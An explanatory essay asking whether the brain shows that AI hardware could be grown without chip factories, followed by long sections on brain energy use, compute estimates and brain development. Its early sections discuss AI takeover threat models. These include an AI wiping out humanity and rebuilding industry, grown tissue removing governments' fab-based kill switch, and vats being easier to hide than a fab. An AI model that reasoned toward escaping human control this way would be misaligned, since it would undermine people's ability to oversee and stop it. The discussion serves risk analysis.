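# The brain as evidence that advanced computation can be grown without factories

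## The argument from the brain, and what it is meant to answer

Today's artificial intelligence runs on computer chips made in factories that only a large industrial economy can keep supplied. The human brain runs on about 20 watts and grows from a single cell using food, water and oxygen. Some writers on the future of AI conclude that an advanced AI would not, in principle, need chip factories for its hardware, since matter that computes at a human level can evidently be grown. They make this argument mostly in reply to the claim that AI cannot do without people.

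### Why an AI might need people

Chips wear out, so an AI needs new ones to keep running, and it needs more of them to run more copies of itself. New chips come only from fabs, which are factories that make chips by lithography. Fabs depend on many firms in many countries for electricity, chemicals, spare parts and trained staff. On this view, an AI that killed off humanity, or just lost its cooperation, would last only as long as its stock of working chips.

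A chip is a piece of silicon carrying billions of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Engineers arrange these into logic gates, which take in a couple of bits and output one, and enough gates together can run a chatbot (National Geographic, *Scientists want to build 'living' computers*). To make a chip, a factory called a fab coats a silicon wafer with light-sensitive material, projects a pattern onto it and develops the pattern, then repeats the process for each layer, aligning it with the last. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, according to the technology news site Silicon Canals. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the newest machines that use this light. They cost up to $400 million each, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026), and ASML has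 5,100 suppliers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. These machines are among the hundreds or thousands of specialised machines in a fab. In July 2026, TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips, committed another $100 billion to build at least four more fabs in Arizona, along with packaging plants (James, 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*).

Workers' knowledge may be even harder to replace than money and machines. In a conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagined every employee of the semiconductor industry vanishing while the machines and textbooks stayed behind (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*). Lee thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a given machine needs and what goes wrong without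 them. Cotra replied that companies have a strong financial incentive to train AI systems on that knowledge, and that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, gives the fullest statement of the dependence claim in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* ("TAI" stands for transformative AI). The group argues that killing everyone would amount to suicide for the AI, because human crews run the power stations and people make the chips. The graphics processing units, or GPUs, that do most AI computing last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, with a few key firms at each step and much of the know-how unwritten. In reply to the objection that an AI could learn to do all this,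 AI Impacts says that the AI could not be confident of its skills until it had practised them, and that people would notice it practising chip manufacture much more easily than they would notice it deceiving them about its aims. AI Impacts acknowledges that the argument presupposes an AI with long-term goals, for which survival matters. One commenter complained that the post never considers the problem as an AI bent on solving it would, and so misses partial remedies. *The Silicon Leash* makes an economic version of the claim, that an artificial superintelligence would need a functioning economy to produce its chips, so neither it nor humanity could safely break with the other.

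*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a definition that can be used to test whether the claim still holds. The definition applies to a population of AI systems together with the physical equipment that sustains them: the chips, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and the robots that maintain that industry. This population is self-sufficient if the AIs could go on making more copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. Cotra takes "indefinitely" to mean until the AIs approach hard physical limits.

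The definition requires the AIs to multiply as well as survive. To keep running, they would have to repair and eventually replace power plants, buildings and chips. They could multiply at first by making their code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the hardware they had, but eventually they would need more hardware. With something like present technology, robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into wafers and etch the wafers into chips. The test also depends on what people have handed over. An AI able to run a power station does not pass if humans still run the power stations and too few robots exist to replace them. No AI comes near passing today. In a later post for the same newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observes that removing the humans from any major sector of the economy would cut its output by 100 per cent, however much machinery remained.

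The definition doesn't require silicon, though. Cotra offers the quartz and the lithography as what growth could look like on hardware similar to today's. The original post in Planned Obsolescence also speculates that AI "code" might one day run inside microscopic machines resembling bacteria, which would copy themselves within hours out of carbon, oxygen and other abundant elements. Showing that AI in general depends on fabs would require ruling out all such alternatives, including the kind of hardware that already exists in the brain.

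### Two writers who bring in the brain

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain for clues to future AI, wrote the reply as a short imagined dialogue in an online comment thread. Byrnes's side first suggests that a power-seeking AI might wipe out civilisation with a plague and send drones after the survivors. The other side objects that the AI would not want to, because it wants to survive and needs people to make chips, mine minerals and run the grid. Byrnes answers that the AI could start with a few dexterous remote-controlled robots and a solar cell, and rebuild an industrial civilisation over decades. The opponent replies that chip factories take too much labour to run, supply and maintain, so the AI could scavenge old chips but never make new ones. The old chips would eventually fail, the opponent argues, and an AI that foresaw this would leave humanity alone. Byrnes's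 side then asks, "What about brains-in-vats?!"

A brain in a vat here means a whole brain, or living tissue of comparable size, that works outside a body. Byrnes leaves the reasoning out of the dialogue but gives it in a later comment on the essay *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He argues that the existence of brains shows that self-assembling, brain-like computing devices can grow in vats, with robots tending them, from raw materials as ordinary as plants and oxygen.

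That sentence is in parentheses, and Byrnes's case does not rest on it. The main reply in the same comment is that an AI could salvage existing hardware. Suppose everyone has died and one AI remains, with the abilities of the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a chip wired to a solar panel and controlling two robots remotely. Each further chip and panel the robots collect lets another copy of the AI run, and each robot they assemble from scrap adds capacity for physical work. Solar cells work for 30 years. Byrnes's opponent in the exchange had expected the AI to stop running within weeks, when the power grid failed. After learning that the AI did not need the grid, the opponent agreed, without any appeal to a brain in a vat, that it could rebuild the supply chains, though slowly and painfully.

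Byrnes also doubts that a chip industry has to be as elaborate as the present one, which decades of competition have optimised for cost rather than simplicity. Electron-beam lithography, which draws circuit patterns with a beam of electrons, gives finer detail than extreme ultraviolet light, and Byrnes thinks the machines are far easier to build. They are also so slow that compensating would take millions of them, filling square kilometres of warehouse. No human business would do that, but an AI with no competitors and plenty of time might. Byrnes does not rule out molecular-scale manufacturing either.

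Much of this depends on how many chips one AI needs, as Byrnes points out in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). Byrnes gave a 75 per cent probability that a single high-end gaming computer of that year would be enough to run an AI at human level and human speed. If each robot instead needed 10,000 high-end GPUs, the salvage story would, by Byrnes's account, largely fail. A replacement for the chip would then matter much more.

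Breck Yunits, a programmer, came to the same idea from a worry about who can stop AI. Yunits's essay *Could in vitro brains power AI?* (2024) starts from the observation that AI processors cannot copy themselves from molecules found in nature. They come from a limited number of fabs, which cost billions and are hard to hide, and Yunits supposes that the United States military could knock out all of them within a day. The fabs therefore give a superpower a kill switch for AI. Yunits suggests that even superpowers would lose this kill switch if brains grown in vitro, meaning in laboratory vessels, replaced GPUs.

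Yunits thinks it is possible to grow advanced computation without factories because nature already performs efficient computation, of the kind an artificial neural network does, in organic material that reproduces itself. The essay compares this to how scientists measured the Sun's energy and deduced that a source far more powerful than chemical reactions must exist. The comparison is a good one, but it also shows that such a deduction is of little help to an engineer, since physicists' correct conclusion about the Sun did not give them a design for a reactor.

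Yunits sketches a rough design for the brain. Lab-grown meat companies are learning to produce tissue in bulk; Neuralink and its competitors are developing ways to pass signals to and from neurons; and existing AI systems, which don't get bored, could train the tissue by rewarding it for the right responses, perhaps also adjusting its chemistry. Yunits suggests that a shipping container full of brain tissue might hold the computing potential of 20,000 Einsteins, and guesses that something of the sort could be viable in 15 to 20 years at the earliest, but disclaims any expert insight. According to a note in the essay, Yunits learned of the existing research on small lumps of lab-grown brain tissue only after publishing it. The design is best read as an intelligent outsider's conjecture, but researchers who work on such tissue start from much the same observation. *Harnessing Intelligence from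 Brain Cells In Vitro*, a scientific review of the field by Kagan, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025), opens with the efficiency of biological brains.

Byrnes and Yunits each argue against a reassurance based on chip fabs. Byrnes's imagined opponent believes an AI will spare humanity because it needs chips. Yunits examines the claim that governments can always stop AI by destroying the fabs. Both reassurances would fail if hardware could grow. In the comments under *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, one reader made the general suggestion that an AI might find a much simpler way to manufacture the material it runs on. The brain gives that suggestion an existing example.

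### The steps of the argument

Neither writer sets out the reasoning in full, and most of the disagreement is about steps that both treat only briefly. A neuron is a nerve cell that signals with brief electrical impulses, and a synapse is a junction through which one neuron influences another. On the usual account, the brain computes by passing impulses through synapses and learns largely by changing how strongly the synapses transmit them.

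The whole argument then runs as follows.

1. A human brain computes, and what it computes is enough for human-level thought.
2. It does this on about 20 watts, and it grows from one cell out of common materials, with no fab at any stage.
3. Whatever exists is physically possible.
4. People or machines with the right knowledge could bring about the same growth, or enough of it, outside a body and with means they can obtain.
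5. They could get the resulting tissue to do the work that an AI now does on chips.
6. They could do so on a sufficient scale, before the existing chips give out, and with supporting equipment that needs neither fabs nor human labour.

Conclusion: an AI that needs new hardware could grow it, and so does not depend on fabs or on the human economy behind them.

Readers can stop at three different places on the way down this list, and each stopping place has its own conclusion.

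The weakest conclusion is that physics permits grown computation at human level. It needs only premises 1 to 3, which few people would dispute. The brain serves here as what writers on AI call an existence proof, an actual instance that shows a thing is possible without showing how to make it. This conclusion needs careful handling because every human birth already satisfies it. A newborn is a person with a body, who came out of another person's body and will need years of care, and premise 2 mentions none of that. "No fab at any stage" is correct, but it does not mean that the process needs no complicated equipment.

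A stronger conclusion is that someone could engineer such a thing. This adds premise 4, which requires a buildable route, meaning a sequence of steps, each achievable with available means, that ends in a working product. The existence of brains gives this conclusion some support because it shows that such an object can exist, but it doesn't show how many of the steps anyone could carry out. Byrnes's phrase "it is possible to grow" can mean either conclusion, and a reader who accepts it in the weak sense may find that the argument later relies on the strong one.

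All six premises are needed to conclude that grown tissue could replace chips for an AI that needs them, which is the conclusion that would free an AI from fabs. Premise 5 could mean either that an AI moves into the tissue, carrying over what it has learned, or that it only trains the tissue to do useful work. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* flatly denies that AI computations can migrate into biological material. If that is right, an AI could still put trained tissue to work, but it would not be making the further copies of itself that Cotra's definition calls for.

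Premise 6 is easy to overlook because the vat draws more attention than the equipment around it. Yunits's scheme has electrodes touching the neurons and conventional AI systems running the training, and Byrnes's has robots tending the vats. All of these contain chips, so unless salvaged chips suffice, both schemes would still need a fab for their support equipment. Grown tissue would also have to take over before the existing chips wear out, and estimates of how long they last differ. AI Impacts gives GPUs five to seven years. Byrnes cites reports that they last for decades, and expects that an AI unable to replace them would keep them cool and free of dust. Byrnes's brains-in-vats proposal immediately met the objection that brains take too long to train. This objection doesn't affect the weakest conclusion, but it bears directly on whether grown tissue could take over in time.

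The existence of brains fully answers the strongest form of the dependence claim, that computing hardware of human ability could only ever come from a fab. Byrnes's imagined opponent makes a more practical claim, that an AI that expected its chips to fail would not dare to kill the people who make them. To remove that restraint, the AI would need good grounds for expecting the replacement to work. AI Impacts' point about untested skills applies to vats of neurons at least as much as to fabs, since nobody has yet run anything on an artificially grown brain of human size. But AI Impacts also relied on humans noticing the AI practicing those skills, and a room of culture vessels would be much easier to hide than a fab.

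## How much computing the brain does on 20 watts

The brain's power consumption is the best-established number in the argument. The amount of computing it does with that power is much less certain. Serious estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, so the brain could be anywhere from slightly less efficient than an AI chip to thousands of times more efficient.

### Where the power goes

A person who eats 2,400 kilocalories a day uses an average of 116 watts. The brain uses about a fifth of that, or 23 watts, according to *Power of a Human Brain*, a page of collected physics figures. Writers who start from a rounder 100 watts for the body get 20 watts for the brain, which is the energy in roughly 100 grams of sugar a day. The neuroscientist Marcus Raichle notes in *The restless brain* that the brain makes up only 2 per cent of body weight, so it uses ten times as much energy as its weight would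 suggest.

Thinking hard barely changes the brain's 20-watt power use. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) describes a review by Jamadar's lab of studies that tracked glucose use and blood flow with brain scanners. A brain busy with a task used just 5 per cent more energy than a brain at rest. The brain therefore uses nearly all of the 20 watts whether or not it is working on a task, and a brain kept in a vat would have to be fed even when it had no work to do.

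Most of the brain's energy goes to signalling. A neuron keeps a voltage across its outer membrane by pumping ions (electrically charged atoms) in and out. Each impulse lets some ions flow back, and the pumps then use chemical fuel to restore the voltage. In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, Attwell and Laughlin (2001) calculated this energy use for rodents. They attributed 47 per cent to the impulses, 34 per cent to the effects of impulses on the receiving neurons, 13 per cent to holding the resting voltage, and 3 per cent to recycling glutamate, the main chemical that carries excitatory signals across synapses.

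Later work has revised some of these shares. Attwell and Laughlin based their estimate of the energy used by an impulse on the squid's giant axon (an axon is a neuron's output fibre), but vertebrate axons waste less energy, according to the review *Synapses*. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a 2025 review, reports that the sodium entering during an impulse exceeds the theoretical minimum by only 25 per cent. It also suggests that the old energy budget may have understated the energy needed to recycle the tiny sacs that release glutamate. Even with these corrections, signalling remains the brain's main use of energy. Raichle puts its share at 60 to 80 per cent, but warns about how researchers reached that figure.

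How much of the signalling counts as computing depends on where one draws the line. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) draws on an energy audit by Levy and Calvert (2021) to say that about 95 per cent of neural energy goes to communication and only the small remainder to the brain's counterpart to arithmetic. But when an impulse changes the voltage of the next neuron, it both delivers a message and adds a term to a sum. If that effect counts as computing, Attwell and Laughlin's figures can put computing's share at a third of the energy budget. The split matters less than it seems to when comparing brains with chips, because chips also use most of their energy to move data, and neurons must communicate to pass their results on. The usual estimates therefore count the whole 20 watts as power for computation.

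### Counting synaptic operations

The standard calculation takes one synaptic operation, the effect of one impulse passing through one synapse, as the unit of brain computation. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, a review of brain-inspired computing, assumes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (100 trillion to a quadrillion) and an average of 0.7 impulses a second. With the lower synapse count, the sum is:

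10¹⁴ synapses × 0.7 impulses per second = 7 × 10¹³ synaptic operations per second

7 × 10¹³ operations per second ÷ 20 watts = 3.5 × 10¹² operations per second per watt

The higher count gives ten times as much, so the range is 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per second per watt. A watt is one joule per second, so this is also the number of operations the brain performs per joule. Each operation uses between 0.03 and 0.3 trillionths of a joule.

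Both inputs are uncertain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain*, a report based partly on conversations with more than 30 experts, finds that most estimates put the synapse count between 1,000 and 10,000 per neuron. The firing rate is harder to pin down. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates used 100 as an average, which makes the brain look over a hundred times more active than Olin-Ammentorp's figure does. The brain's energy supply rules out an average that high. Carlsmith cites a calculation by Lennie (2003) that an average of 1.8 impulses a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. If impulses take less energy than people thought in 2003, the limit is somewhat higher, but hardly 100. Electrode recordings may also have led people to overestimate the rate, since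 they tend to pick up the active cells. By one estimate, more than 90 per cent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent.

Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 impulse a second. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes prefers the bottom of both ranges, 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 impulses a second. This is partly because the large cortical neurons with thousands of synapses each are not typical of the whole brain. His figures give 10¹³ operations a second. At 20 watts, that is half a trillion operations per joule, a seventh of Olin-Ammentorp's lowest figure.

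### From synapses to arithmetic

Chip makers rate chips in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a chip performs each second on numbers with a decimal point. Comparing a brain with a chip on that scale requires deciding how many FLOP one synaptic operation counts as.

One operation per impulse at a synapse is a reasonable first estimate. An impulse either arrives or it doesn't, and if it does, it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A computer can represent this with a single addition. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough, since the evidence suggests that a synapse stores only a few bits.

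Real synapses do more than this. After an impulse, ion channels open and close over a few milliseconds, and the timing may affect when the next neuron fires. Carlsmith cites Sarpeshkar (2010), who estimates 40 FLOP for that alone. The count also has to include the processing that determines whether a neuron fires, and the changes in synapses as the brain learns. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic operation to cover such complications, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to do everything a brain does, given the right software, and sees a less than 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s would be needed.

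Byrnes thinks one FLOP or less is plenty and regards 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound, mainly because imitating a machine in detail takes far more computation than doing the machine's job. A laptop takes orders of magnitude longer to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying two numbers than to multiply them directly. Byrnes also mentions the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful imitation struggled to make one run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz computer, a thousand times faster than the console. Less exact imitations had played the same games on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s.

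An experiment on artificial networks gives Byrnes some support. Neurons receive their inputs on branches called dendrites, and researchers have long suspected that each branch does some processing of its own, which would raise the FLOP count. In *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an image-recognition network with branched units instead of the usual simple ones. With the same number of adjustable parameters, it performed about as well as the original, but it could work with as little as a quarter of the units sending output to the next layer. That suggests branches save wiring and add little computing power. The model neurons are much simpler than living ones, so the result doesn't settle the FLOP count for real tissue.

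At the other extreme, *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) cites a calculation that mimicking a human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. The calculation starts from the energy used by the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Byrnes's calculator example shows why this is a poor measure of how much thinking the brain does. It counts the energy needed to simulate the brain's biological detail, which is like measuring a calculator's work by the energy needed to simulate its every transistor. Chiel and colleagues concede that nobody may know the brain's efficiency in these units until someone defines a biological equivalent of the FLOP.

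Carlsmith compares estimating the brain's computing power to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. You can work out a number of bricks that would be enough, but it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to. The brain estimates are likewise amounts of computation that would be enough to do what the brain does. Dividing one of them by 20 watts therefore tends to overstate the brain's efficiency, because a well-designed program might do the same work with far fewer operations.

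### Chips and brains, per operation and per word

Olin-Ammentorp compared the synaptic figures with a survey of 170 AI accelerators, which are chips designed for the arithmetic of neural networks. Most fall below even 3.5 trillion operations per joule, though some that work with 4-bit or 8-bit whole numbers approach or pass that mark. On current trends, a digital multiplication could use no more energy than a synaptic operation within about a decade. Nvidia's R200, which entered production in 2026, has an advertised peak of about 25 trillion low-precision operations per joule, according to Sharma. That is well inside the range Olin-Ammentorp gives for the brain.

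The brain compares less well on energy per word. People speak at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain spends about 6 joules on each word. Olin-Ammentorp took public measurements of 12 large language models running on Nvidia's data-centre chips, assumed two tokens per word (tokens are the chunks of text that models work with), and found that the models used distinctly less energy per word than people do. A speaking person's brain is also handling sight, balance and breathing, but Olin-Ammentorp argues that this energy should count because none of these tasks is optional for a brain. A bigger problem is that the measure treats all words as equal and leaves out both the silent thought behind a person's sentence and the long hidden reasoning that many models now do before answering.

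Chips can use less energy per word than the brain, even though they use more per operation, because language models do less arithmetic for each word. In Byrnes's rough calculation, one pass in each direction through GPT-3, a language model from 2020, takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Byrnes assumes that a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, handles language and concepts, and that a thought takes 0.3 seconds. On those assumptions, the brain does about ten times as many operations per thought as GPT-3 does in its two passes.

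The low energy per word also depends on serving many users at once, so that they share the energy used to fetch the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine what it does. The weights sit in memory, apart from the circuits that do the arithmetic. Wu and colleagues report that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 quadrillionths of a joule, while fetching them from memory takes about 64,000 times as much. That fetch uses thousands of times more energy than a synaptic operation in the brain, where the synapse both stores the connection's strength and applies it.

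Chips get around this by batching, which means fetching each weight once and using it for many requests. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token at a batch size of *b* as *m* + *k*/*b*, where *k* is the fixed energy needed to load the weights and *m* is the energy each request adds. With one user, every token uses the full *k*. With a hundred users, each token uses a hundredth of *k*, though each user waits longer for a reply. A brain is efficient without batching, which would be an advantage for a lone robot that needs to think quickly.

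Estimates of the brain's memory capacity also conflict. Olin-Ammentorp multiplies the number of synapses by 4.7 bits and gets 59 to 590 terabytes, while the accelerator with the most memory in the survey holds 288 gigabytes. Byrnes thinks an adult brain stores far less than its synapses could hold. In 2023 Byrnes put the useful content at 10 gigabytes or less, equivalent to learning 100 bits every second for 25 years. A year later Byrnes raised this limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader pointed to memory savants such as Kim Peek, who is said to have known at least 9,000 books more or less by heart. A human-level mind could fit on one or a few chips by Byrnes's figures, but would need at least hundreds by Olin-Ammentorp's.

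### Why the estimates disagree

In May 2026, Sharma concluded that the brain is 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude (roughly 30 to 3,000 times) more efficient than current AI hardware. Eight months earlier, Olin-Ammentorp had found the gap narrow or closed, based on different assumptions. Sharma estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, far more than Olin-Ammentorp's estimate, and that chips deliver only 10¹² FLOP per joule, because real workloads lose energy to data movement, cooling and idle circuits, which advertised peak figures exclude.

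The table below separates the two choices. It divides each estimate for the brain by 20 watts and compares the result with a chip at Sharma's sustained rate and with the R200 at its advertised peak. A figure above 1 means the brain does more computing per watt.

| Estimate for the brain | Operations per second | Operations per joule | Brain ÷ chip in sustained use | Brain ÷ R200 at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
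| Byrnes, upper bound | 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹² | 5 | 0.2 |
| Olin-Ammentorp | 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ | 3.5 × 10¹² to 3.5 × 10¹³ | 3.5 to 35 | 0.14 to 1.4 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | 50 | 2 |
| Carlsmith, full range | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹¹ to 5 × 10¹⁵ | 0.5 to 5,000 | 0.02 to 200 |
| Sharma | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁵ | 50 to 5,000 | 2 to 200 |

Switching between the two chip figures changes the answer 25-fold, while moving across Carlsmith's range for the brain changes it 10,000-fold, so most of the disagreement is about the brain. Sharma's chip figure seems more realistic for everyday use, but Sharma's brain figures look high because they start at the level Carlsmith considers probably sufficient. Using the sustained chip rate and either Byrnes's or Carlsmith's preferred number, the brain leads by a substantial 5 to 50 times, though engineers have closed larger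 gaps.

### How much better a computer could be

Erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, called the Landauer limit. At room temperature, one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. The brain performs a few trillion operations per joule, which looks very inefficient by comparison.

Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain's energy use is fairly close to the physical minimum. The Landauer limit, the least energy needed to erase a bit, applies to a bit that is wrong half the time, and reliable bits take more energy. Cannell estimates that a synapse needs about 100,000 charge carriers to average out the noise when multiplying with 8-bit precision, which sets a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt for all the brain's synapses together. Sending signals through the brain's wiring takes about the same amount again. Cannell puts the brain's actual consumption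 at 10 watts, half the usual figure, and concludes that a device of the same size could be about ten times more efficient. A 2021 graphics chip used about 300 watts for similar throughput.

On this account, the brain is slow because slowness saves energy. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, a million times slower than a chip's clock. Cannell estimates that a brain-like device running at chip speed would draw 10 megawatts and get hotter than the surface of the Sun. An AI that relied on grown tissue would be efficient but think at human speed, and could do more thinking only by growing more brains.

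Not everyone accepts that the brain is near a limit. Answering a similar claim by someone else, Byrnes observes that an axon uses energy in proportion to its length just to carry a bit, which in principle requires erasing no information. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* calls an earlier critique of Cannell's thesis unconvincing because the critic relied on exotic computers that avoid erasing information. If Cannell is right, ordinary chips will never beat the brain's efficiency by much. That would make grown tissue more attractive in the long run, but it would not show whether anyone can grow it.

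### What the 20 watts leave out

A brain needs a body to feed it, cool it and remove its waste, and together they use about 100 watts. A brain in a vat would need machines to do those jobs, and in existing devices that use living neurons, the supporting equipment uses far more power than the cells. In a comment under *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimates that 1,000 graphics chips could run 1,000 brain-sized AIs at about 1 kilowatt each. That is 100 times worse than a brain but only 10 times worse than a whole person.

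A brain also has to grow up before it is useful. Running a brain at 20 watts for 20 years takes about 3.5 megawatt-hours, and the whole body uses about 17.5 megawatt-hours, not counting the energy lost in growing the food. This is little energy by the standards of AI. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that 25 years of human life use about as much energy as training a language model with 10 billion parameters, which is a small model today. Byrnes estimates that raising a newborn into a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computing as one year of that engineer's work, and quotes an estimate of several hundred million for the corresponding ratio in AI systems.

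However, a company can train a model once and copy it onto any number of chips, while every brain has to learn for itself. If a training run used 100 gigawatt-hours, the same energy would raise about 5,700 people. With more than 5,700 copies running, the training would have used less energy per copy than raising a person does. An AI's ability to multiply depends more on copying than on the efficiency of each synapse.

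### Whether the brain has to beat the chip

The brain is hardware that grows without a fab, and that would be just as true if chips used a tenth of the power. The argument about fabs therefore requires only that the tissue do useful work on an amount of energy its keeper can supply, not that it be more efficient than silicon. A few solar panels could keep one brain running at 20 watts, or even at several hundred with pumps and heaters, provided something turned their output into sugar. A brain that needed a megawatt would be much harder to supply.

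Whether the brain's computing is good enough also depends on the kind of work. Most people need pencil and paper to multiply two four-digit numbers, so an estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain does not mean that a person can do 10¹⁵ sums a second.

Efficiency affects whether anyone develops the technology in time. While fabs exist, grown tissue has to compete with chips, and being 5 to 50 times more energy-efficient would attract few buyers if energy is a small part of the total cost. Cannell estimates, for example, that a human worker costs 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as the energy the worker uses. The labour and equipment needed to keep tissue alive could easily cancel out the savings on electricity. An AI that counted on grown tissue to replace its chips might then have to develop the technology itself, with no industry to learn from.

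Byrnes's salvage plan also depends on these uncertain estimates, because it works only if each AI needs few chips. A human-level mind would need little more than one gaming card from 2022 if it takes 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and about 1,200 if it takes 10¹⁷. The case for grown brains is strongest if the brain does a great deal of computing that chips can match only at great expense, and that is also when a substitute for the brain would be hardest to build any other way.

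## How a brain builds itself, and what it needs from outside

If building a brain's equal from other parts is so hard, the obvious alternative is to grow one. An embryo does this without a blueprint of the finished brain. Its cells divide, move and connect in response to the chemicals and cells around them. The genome, the full set of DNA in each cell, is too small to list the resulting connections, even if it held nothing else. Growing a brain doesn't require a chip factory, but it does require a living cell to start from and a great deal of help from other living things.

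### From one cell to a circuit

Two weeks after conception, a human embryo is a flat oval two cell layers thick, with no brain cells. *The Basics of Brain Development* (Stiles and Jernigan, 2010) describes how the first ones arise. Some cells of the upper layer move through a slit in the oval to the space underneath. Those travelling along the midline pass a small signalling centre, whose chemicals switch on certain genes in them. They then release a protein that causes the cells above them to become neural progenitors, the stem cells that produce the brain and spinal cord. A second signal from the same centre changes over time, so the tissue above the cells that passed early will form the front of the brain, and the tissue above those that passed later will form the hindbrain or spinal cord.

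The sheet of progenitors folds into a tube, and the brain grows from its front end. At first each progenitor divides into two more, so their number doubles with every round. Later, more and more divisions produce one progenitor and one neuron, which never divides again. The type of neuron depends on both the progenitor's age and its surroundings. In experiments that Stiles and Jernigan recount, researchers moved progenitors between animal fetuses at different stages. Young progenitors that would have made neurons for the deepest layer of the cortex made upper-layer neurons when placed in an older brain. Old progenitors placed in a younger brain kept making the same neurons as before.

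Chemical gradients help mark out regions of the cortex. A protein called Pax6 is most concentrated at the front of the cortex, and another, Emx2, at the back. At least two other proteins also take part. Progenitor cells exposed to a lot of Pax6 and little Emx2 produce neurons suited to controlling movement, the reverse mixture produces neurons for vision, and intermediate amounts of both produce neurons for touch. In mice that cannot make Emx2, the visual areas shrink and the areas for touch and movement expand. Without Pax6, the opposite happens. A wrong dose therefore changes the sizes of the areas but does not eliminate them all.

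A chemical signal that spreads by diffusion works poorly over long distances, and a brain grows through several orders of magnitude in size. Kerstjens, Engert and colleagues (2026), in *A lineage-based model of scalable positional information in vertebrate brain development*, propose that cells also inherit information about their position from their ancestor cells. The researchers analysed gene activity across the brains of mice and larval zebrafish and found that patterns spanning thousands of genes stayed stable as the brain developed. Small sets of genes were enough to identify a cell's place in the pattern. This shows that the information is available, but not that growing cells use it.

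Most cortical neurons form near the centre of the brain and have to travel to reach their places near its surface. Progenitors stretch long fibres outwards to the surface, and the neurons climb along them. The first neurons to arrive settle in the deepest layer. Each later wave moves past them until Reelin, a protein released near the surface, signals the neurons to stop. In animals with defective Reelin signalling, the neurons pile up without forming layers.

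Neurons that stop in the wrong place can still work well. *Position-independent emergence of neocortical neuron molecular identity, connectivity and function* (2025) describes mice that lack the gene Eml1 and have a mass of neurons stranded beneath the cortex. The stranded neurons kept their normal molecular identity, made appropriate long-range connections and formed an orderly map of the body. When the researchers silenced the cortex above, the mice could still tell sensory stimuli apart, so they were relying mainly on the misplaced neurons to do it.

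People with misplaced neurons often fare worse. Faults in the human gene FLNA leave clumps of grey matter along the migration route, and *Radiogenomics of congenital brain malformations* links these clumps to seizures and mild cognitive disability. FLNA faults are typically lethal in males, although they also damage the heart and blood vessels. Other migration faults produce an abnormally smooth cortex, as *Understanding the Molecular Basis of Miller–Dieker Syndrome* explains. Brain development can tolerate many local errors, but a fault in one gene that every migrating cell relies on may disrupt the whole cortex.

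Once in place, a neuron grows an axon. Some molecules attract the growth cone at the axon's tip, and others repel it. Axons also find their targets by trial and error, forming and withdrawing synapses within minutes or hours. Axons carrying signals from the senses first connect to a layer called the subplate, and only weeks later to their permanent targets in the cortex. The normal connections don't form without signals from the subplate, but most of its cells are gone by birth. An engineer who copied only the parts of an adult brain would therefore leave out some that it needed to grow.

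Half or more of the neurons in a region normally die as the brain develops, and in parts of the cortex up to 70 per cent do. The leading explanation is that neurons need survival chemicals that their targets release at synapses, so those with effective connections get more of the chemicals and are more likely to live. Nothing has to specify in advance which neurons should survive. Stiles and Jernigan add that cell death may also remove neurons that formed or migrated wrongly, though the evidence for that is limited.

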